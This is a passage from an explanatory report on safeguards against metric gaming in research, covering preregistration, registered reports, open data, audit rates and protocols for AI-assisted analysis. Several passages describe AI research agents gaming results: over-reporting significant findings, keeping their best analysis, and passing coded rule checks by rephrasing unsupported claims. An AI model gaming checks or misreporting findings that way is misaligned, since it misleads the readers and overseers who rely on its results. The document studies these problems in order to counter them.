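The same uncertainty applies to the agents that searched for significant results. A developer could resolve much of it by giving Gunsilius and colleagues' datasets, with a neutral prompt, to the same model before and after training it on scores. If the model already reported far too many significant results before that training, the behavior probably came from human papers. If it did so only afterward, training on scores would be the more likely cause, even if nobody had rewarded the model for a p-value.

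## Choosing safeguards for research rewarded on measurable outputs

A university, funder or journal can change what it counts, limit how researchers analyse their data, or check results afterwards. Some safeguards work by changing what people choose to do, so they have little effect on an honest but careless laboratory or on an AI agent. Others restrict what gets published, regardless of motive.

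### Changing the measure

In 2012 a group of journal editors and publishers drafted the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA). Universities and funders that sign it promise not to judge individual papers or scientists by journal impact factors. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), formed in 2022, also agree to rely mainly on expert judgement and to use numbers only in support. Both reforms are meant to remove the reward for raising a number without improving the research.

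There is little evidence that signing either agreement changes the research people do. A university can sign and still have committees that look up each candidate's h-index. Comparing signatories with other universities wouldn't show whether signing has an effect, because those that sign may already have cared less about metrics. The German pay reform suggests that a real change in hiring criteria would change what researchers do, since professors published more once a longer publication record could get them a better contract. But that reform added a reward, and removing one may not have an equal and opposite effect.

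The Berlin Institute of Health offers its researchers €1,000 in research funds for publishing a null result, a replication or a preregistered preclinical study, according to Inside Higher Ed. It also asks applicants for professorships to describe their five best papers without naming the journals. Ulrich Dirnagl, who helps run the programme, called the bonus "mainly a way to start a conversation", and there are no published figures on its effects.

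A bonus for null results would be easy to game if it were large enough to matter. A study with 20% power will miss a real effect 80% of the time, so the easiest way to earn the bonus is to run small studies. Limiting applicants to five papers seems more promising because it reduces the reward for volume. A careless laboratory that publishes far more papers than a careful one could submit only five, though it could choose its most striking results from a longer list.

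Changing the measure can help even if nobody is gaming it, because committees still select the candidates who score well on it. But expert judgement is a proxy too, and experts may favour candidates who write confidently or trained with famous professors.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

A researcher who publicly preregisters her hypotheses and analyses and follows the plan can't p-hack or present a hypothesis she thought of after seeing the results as a prediction. Preregistration also keeps honest researchers from unintentionally letting the data influence their choice of analysis, so it works whatever the researcher's motives.

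The best-known evidence on trial registration comes from large American heart-disease trials. Kaplan and Irvin found that the share of trials showing a significant benefit fell from 57% to 8% after the government opened its trial registry in 2000. Registration probably contributed, but they studied only 55 trials, and treatments may also have become harder to improve on.

The evidence from psychology is mixed. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites three studies as early evidence that preregistered research reports smaller effects and more null results. But one of the three, by van den Akker and colleagues, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered, and found no difference in effect sizes or in how often they reported null results. The preregistered studies had larger samples. In the political science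 abstracts described earlier, preregistered studies reported null results more often.

One reason for these modest effects is that researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. Claesen and colleagues examined 27 preregistered studies in *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans exactly. Of the other 25, only one disclosed every change and nine disclosed none. Changing a plan can be sensible, for instance if a measuring device breaks, and Powdthavee explained his change to the Thai analysis. But a reader who sees a preregistration badge and doesn't compare the paper with the plan will mistake an undisclosed change for part of the plan.

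Researchers can also game preregistration by writing a vague plan, or by registering ten studies and publishing only the one that works. The second method leaves nine registrations without papers, which anyone searching the registry can at least count.

### Accepting papers before the results exist

For a registered report, a journal reviews the study's question and method and promises to publish the paper whatever the result. This prevents publication bias by the journal and removes the author's main reason to p-hack. Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

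Honest testing can't explain the 96%, because studies with 90% power would succeed only 90% of the time even if every hypothesis were true. The 44% is much more believable. With the same power and a 5% false-positive rate, it implies that about 46% of the hypotheses and about 94% of the positive findings were true. Some of the gap between the two groups probably comes from the choice of hypotheses, because many of the registered reports were replications and researchers may prefer this format for claims they doubt.

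Registered reports also weaken the selection for careless methods. If journals in Smaldino and McElreath's model had published every study regardless of its result, the least careful laboratory would have published only 1.6 times as many papers as the most careful one, instead of almost nine times as many. This benefit doesn't depend on researchers' motives, because the model doesn't include any.

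An author can cheat on a registered report by collecting the data first and then submitting a plan that is certain to succeed. Authors can also withdraw a paper after a disappointing result, but the editors will know. Registered reports don't prevent gift authorship or salami slicing, since each accepted plan still adds a paper to the count.

Publishing without regard to results also has a drawback. Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, point out that readers have limited attention and that some published results won't affect any decision. A doctor, for example, gains little from reading that an obscure supplement does nothing. The drawback is smaller when either result would matter, as when somebody checks an influential paper. According to its *Submissions* page, the journal Replication Research offers a review for reproductions in which the referees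 don't see the results.

### Opening data and code

Sharing data and code lets other people find coding errors and misreported numbers, and try other reasonable analyses. The Institute for Replication organised 67 teams to check 64 articles that *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* that the teams' success depended heavily on where they started.

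| Starting point | Fully reproducible | Partly reproducible | Not reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' final dataset | 58.2% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| Raw data | 28.4% | 34.3% | 37.3% |

(The percentages match the 67 team reports, not the 64 articles, so they seem to count a few articles more than once.)

The difference between the rows matters because researchers make many of their choices before the final dataset exists. A psychologist who drops participants for answering suspiciously fast can share a final dataset that reproduces her results but doesn't show that she removed anyone. A journal that wants to limit this freedom has to require the raw data and the code that cleans them.

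*Psychological Science* began by awarding badges to articles with open data. *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* checked 25 of these articles from 2014 and 2015, and could reproduce the target results of only nine (36%) without help from the authors. In the initial checks, 16 of the 25 contained at least one number that was off by more than 10%. Authors could earn the badge by posting data files that nobody else could use. The newer figure of 58.2% suggests some improvement, though the two projects used different standards.

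Higher rates in other projects can be misleading. In *The Reproducibility of Statistical Results in Psychological Research*, Artner, Verliefde and colleagues (2020) reproduced 70% of 232 claims from 46 articles, about five claims per article, using raw data that authors had given them. If each claim independently has a 70% chance of reproducing, all five will reproduce only 17% of the time, so reproducing 70% of claims is no better than reproducing 28.4% of articles. Similarly, Brodeur et al. (2026) found that more than 85% of claims were reproducible in journals that require authors to share data and code, and that 72% of significant estimates remained significant in the same direction under other analyses.

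Code can also reproduce a published number that is wrong. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) cites a large project in economics and political science that found coding errors in 25% of papers, excluding minor problems such as a missing software package. In one paper, the code gave two racial groups the same value, and correcting this changed the main findings.

People also look for such errors selectively. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants were almost 20% more likely to spot a simple coding error when it produced an unexpected result. Errors that support the expected answer therefore tend to go unnoticed, even without dishonesty. A journal can reduce this bias by checking code according to a fixed routine, whatever the result.

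Software reduces the work of routine checks. Metacheck, described in The 20% Statistician's *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026), looks for missing files, broken file paths and reported values that the code doesn't compute. It could save honest authors a lot of trouble, but it can't detect whether researchers chose an analysis for its result.

### The retracted evidence that these practices raise replication rates

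In 2023 Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The paper seemed to show that preregistration, large samples and open materials work well together. Four laboratories had used these practices to test 16 new findings, and 86% of the replications succeeded.

The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The paper stated that its analyses were preregistered, but the ones behind its main claim were not. The editors were also concerned that the researchers had chosen outcome measures and analyses after seeing the data. The paper was in favour of preregistration, but its reviewers and readers initially missed its undisclosed departure from the practice.

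The retraction doesn't show that the practices fail. But even a perfectly preregistered version would have been weak evidence for them, because the project had no comparison group of laboratories working in the usual way. The four laboratories might have been unusually good at choosing hypotheses. A better test would randomly assign some research teams to follow the practices and then compare how often their findings replicate with how often other teams' do.

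### How many outputs to audit

Audits deter gaming if the expected cost of being caught exceeds the gain. Let G be the gain from gaming, C the cost of exposure, a the share of outputs audited, and d the chance that an audit detects gaming when it is there. Gaming doesn't pay if

a × d × C > G

If gaming brings a gain of 1, exposure brings a loss of 10, and an audit detects 70% of cases, the audit rate a must exceed 1 / (0.7 × 10), or about 14%. The table shows the audit rate needed under other assumptions, with the gain still at 1.

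| Chance that an audit detects gaming | Exposure costs 10 | Exposure costs 5 | Exposure costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14% | 29% | 71% |
| 30% | 33% | 67% | Impossible |
| 10% | 100% | Impossible | Impossible |

The teams that checked *Psychological Science* covered about 44% of eligible articles, well above 14%. If the penalty for exposure is 10, audits at that rate would deter any practice they detected more than about 23% of the time. Audits may detect invented numbers that often, but they won't detect p-hacking that often if they only rerun the published analysis, because a p-hacked result reproduces as well as any other.

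The exposure cost may also be much lower than 10. Journals have retracted about 29% of the suspected paper-mill articles that Richardson and colleagues traced. If buyers face the same odds, they gain on average from buying a paper unless the harm from a retraction is more than about 3.5 times the paper's value to them. A doctor whose paper is retracted five years after it earned him a promotion may lose very little.

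Heavier penalties would reduce the number of audits needed but do more harm to people wrongly accused. Suppose 5% of papers involve gaming, and an audit detects 70% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of honest papers. Out of 1,000 audited papers, it correctly flags 35 and wrongly flags 19, so about a third of the accused are innocent. A university should therefore treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate. More than a third of the attempts to reproduce *Psychological Science* results from raw data failed, and most of those authors had probably just kept poor records.

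Deterrence depends on human motives more than any other safeguard here does. If nobody changes their behaviour, auditing 14% of outputs with 70% detection catches only 10% of the gaming. An honest but careless laboratory has no reason to think the threat of an audit applies to it, and in the selection model, replication had to be very common before it favoured careful laboratories. An AI agent has no reputation to lose, though its user does. With agents, it makes more sense to audit every output and discard the bad ones, especially if the agents' logs record the analyses they abandoned.

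Auditing everything requires cheap auditors, and AI models can't yet fully replace people. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which teams assessed the reproducibility of quantitative social science. Teams led by an AI model did worse than teams that AI only assisted, and the assisted teams did no better than people working without AI.

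Automated audits can also become targets for gaming. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) warns that authors may improve their papers only in ways that help them pass the screen. Journals can make this harder by choosing the checks at random after a paper arrives, because authors then don't know which checks to prepare for.

### Preregistering for a language model that does not exist yet

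Ordinary preregistration assumes that the researcher hasn't seen the data. This is hard to guarantee when the data come from a language model, because a researcher can secretly run a public model as often as she likes before writing her plan. She can then preregister whichever prompt gave the answer she wanted.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose that a researcher register her prompts, settings and tests, along with a rule for which future models qualify, and then run the analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards. She can't have tuned her prompt to that model, and a prompt that manipulates the results from one model often fails on the next.

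The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, using two tasks with known answers. In one, the models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, though presumably none were. In the other, they judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, though neither day was lower on average. A combination counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

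| Task | Successful hacks | Hacks that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |

The team also followed its own protocol, registering the experiment in March 2026 and waiting for the next qualifying model, Grok 4.20. Six of seven earlier hacks failed on that model. Choosing the most promising hack helped the cheater somewhat, but the protocol still blocked at least 60% of attempts. A researcher who registered on a random day would have waited about two weeks on average for a new model.

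The food-diary result is weaker than it looks because the 53% threshold is low. A model guessing at random on 100 diaries would reach it about 31% of the time. In the published results, 44 of 184 usable combinations (24%) counted as hacks, and 27% of hacks carried over to the next model. A previous success therefore gave the cheater almost no advantage, which is the protocol's goal, but many of those successes were probably luck. Only two combinations reached the roughly 59% needed for a significant result. The review task is more convincing. There, 12% of combinations counted as hacks and 26% of hacks carried over, so the protocol reduced the cheater's advantage but didn't remove it.

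A cheater could also register several prompts separately and publish only the one that works. If each prompt independently has a 27% chance of carrying over, at least one of five will do so about 80% of the time. Readers would have to search the registry to find the other four.

The protocol applies only when a language model produces the data. It doesn't help when an agent analyses an existing survey, because a new model would search the same data. Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents addresses a related problem by having researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether irrelevant numbers sway language models' estimates. The results ranged from a strong effect in one direction to a strong effect in the other. But the disclosure relies on researchers' honesty, since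 nobody else can see the trials they leave out.

### Requiring attempts to refute a result

An agent can search for an analysis that undermines a claim as easily as for one that supports it. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that observational claims made with an agent's help should come with the best attempt to refute them. They also suggest that researchers submit analyses others can run, so that reviewers' own agents can try to refute the main claim.

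To show the danger, they gave two agents the same American health survey. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no link. The first found that each extra 10 units of vitamin D went with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second reported no association (p = 0.855).

These results conflict less than Fa and Culjak suggest. Converted to the same scale, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, so it includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's analysis was too imprecise to detect a link, so its result wasn't evidence against one.

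Authors could game a refutation requirement in the same way, by running weak tests that their claim is likely to survive. If each test has only a 20% chance of exposing a false claim, about a third of false claims will survive five independent tests. The requirement is more useful if someone else chooses the tests and authors have to report each test's statistical power. Tests run by an outsider don't depend on anyone's motives, but they can only find problems that are visible in the existing data. A refutation that needs a new experiment will still cost money.

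Developers can also build such checks into an agent. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes a research agent with coded rules that reject faulty work and explain why. Over 36 runs, two-thirds of the rejections were for how results were selected, typically because the agent had run many analyses and its draft still presented a nonsignificant one as a finding. Only one rejection was for a number without a proper source. After each rejection, the agent tries again until it passes or runs out of steps. This could favour drafts that satisfy the rule without fixing the problem. For example, one rule rejects words such as "first" and "unstudied", and an agent can satisfy it by rephrasing an unsupported claim.

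### Robustness checks when analysis is nearly free

Economists usually support a finding with robustness checks, which used to be persuasive partly because they took work. Sekeres, in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, shows that a fixed number of favourable checks becomes weaker evidence as authors can try more analyses and report the best ones.

Suppose 20% of hypotheses are true, and a reasonable analysis supports a true hypothesis 50% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. Suppose also that the analyses are independent and a journal requires three favourable checks. Sekeres's formula gives the following probabilities that a qualifying paper's hypothesis is true.

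| Analyses the author can try | If the author picks the three checks | If the editor picks three at random and all are favourable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 77% | 99.6% |
| 50 | 35% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 22% | 99.6% |

With 100 analyses to choose from, a researcher with a false hypothesis can find three that support it 88% of the time, so the editor learns almost nothing from the checks. One solution is to require more checks as analyses become easier to run. Of 100 independent analyses, about 5 should support a false hypothesis and about 50 a true one, so requiring 25 supporting analyses would separate false hypotheses from true ones well.

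The required number of checks can become impractical. In *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, Fishman and Sekeres estimate how much AI agents have sped up analysis in economics. According to a blog summary by dyb, an agent reproduced a baseline analysis in 14 minutes, compared with at least 40 hours for a person, so it was about 172 times faster. A journal that used to see 50 checks would then need about 7,000 to keep the same share of false findings. This figure rests on that single comparison, and Fishman and Sekeres present it as an illustration of why counting checks no longer works.

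Random checks by the editor avoid this escalation, as the last column of the table shows. Requiring all three checks to be favourable would reject seven in eight true hypotheses, so a real editor would run more checks and require a smaller share to be favourable. Sekeres stresses that someone must fix the list of reasonable analyses before seeing any results. Otherwise the author can draw up a list of analyses that all give favourable results, or test many hypotheses and submit the one whose list gives the best results. Real analyses of the same data also overlap, so each extra check adds less information than in the example.

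Random checks don't depend on the author's motives, so they would work equally well on an agent that keeps its best result. Agents can also carry out the checks. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), AI agents tried alternative analyses of 579 findings they had already reproduced from medical papers. They flagged 55 findings (9.5%) where the alternative analysis had a major effect on the result. At that rate, an editor could send just the flagged papers to a human expert.

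Publishing null results also limits the damage when researchers can easily run many analyses. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) proves that if researchers can search without limit and never publish a null result, a significant finding is no more likely to be true than the hypothesis was beforehand. In the example above, that probability is 20%. But if a researcher has a 50% chance of stopping and publishing each time she gets a null result, the false-positive rate rises only to about 9.5%, and about 64% of significant findings are true, compared with 71% for an honest single test.

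### Why publishing some manipulated findings can be optimal

The drawbacks of eliminating all manipulation can outweigh the benefits. Jagadeesan and Viviano study a journal that wants to publish large effects and researchers who can exaggerate their results, though doing so has some downside for them, such as a risk to their reputation.

Suppose a drug trial is worth readers' attention if the effect is at least 10 points, and a researcher gains 1 from publication but loses 0.25 for each point of exaggeration. If the journal publishes every reported effect of at least 10, a researcher who finds an effect of 7 will report 10, because she gains 1 and loses only 0.75. The journal could instead set a higher threshold for guaranteed publication and, below it, make the chance of acceptance rise gradually with the reported effect.

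| Reported effect | Chance of publication |
|---|---|
| 8 or less | 0% |
| 9 | 25% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 12 or more | 100% |

Each extra point now raises the chance of publication by 25 percentage points, which exactly offsets the downside of exaggerating by a point, so nobody gains by exaggerating. But the journal now publishes some results of 9 that aren't worth reading about and rejects some useful results of 10 and 11.

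A researcher who gets a result of 11 for a drug does equally well by reporting it honestly or by exaggerating it to 12. The journal is better off if she exaggerates, because it then always publishes a useful finding that is only slightly wrong. If harm is the square of the error, readers who believe 12 when the result was 11 suffer a harm of 1, while readers who assume that the drug does nothing suffer a harm of 121. Jagadeesan and Viviano prove that some manipulation of this kind occurs under the best publication rule in their model.

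They also show that a journal may be right to accept studies that researchers could have manipulated, even when it could insist on preregistered experiments. If an experiment costs a researcher 60% of what a publication is worth to her, she won't run it unless she has at least a 60% chance of publication, so the journal would have to accept many dull results to get any experiments at all. A cheaper observational study may be the better choice even if it is sometimes biased.

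The argument assumes that researchers weigh costs and benefits, and that the journal knows what those costs are. It also assumes that readers take published results at face value, so it doesn't count the damage if people stop trusting a journal they know tolerates exaggeration. It supports tolerating small exaggerations of real effects, but not invented data.

The case for tolerating exaggeration is weaker when analysis takes little effort. If an agent reduced the effort of exaggerating an effect by one point from 0.25 to 0.01, the chance of publication could rise by only one percentage point for each extra point of reported effect. The result would then hardly affect whether the journal published the paper, much as in registered reports.
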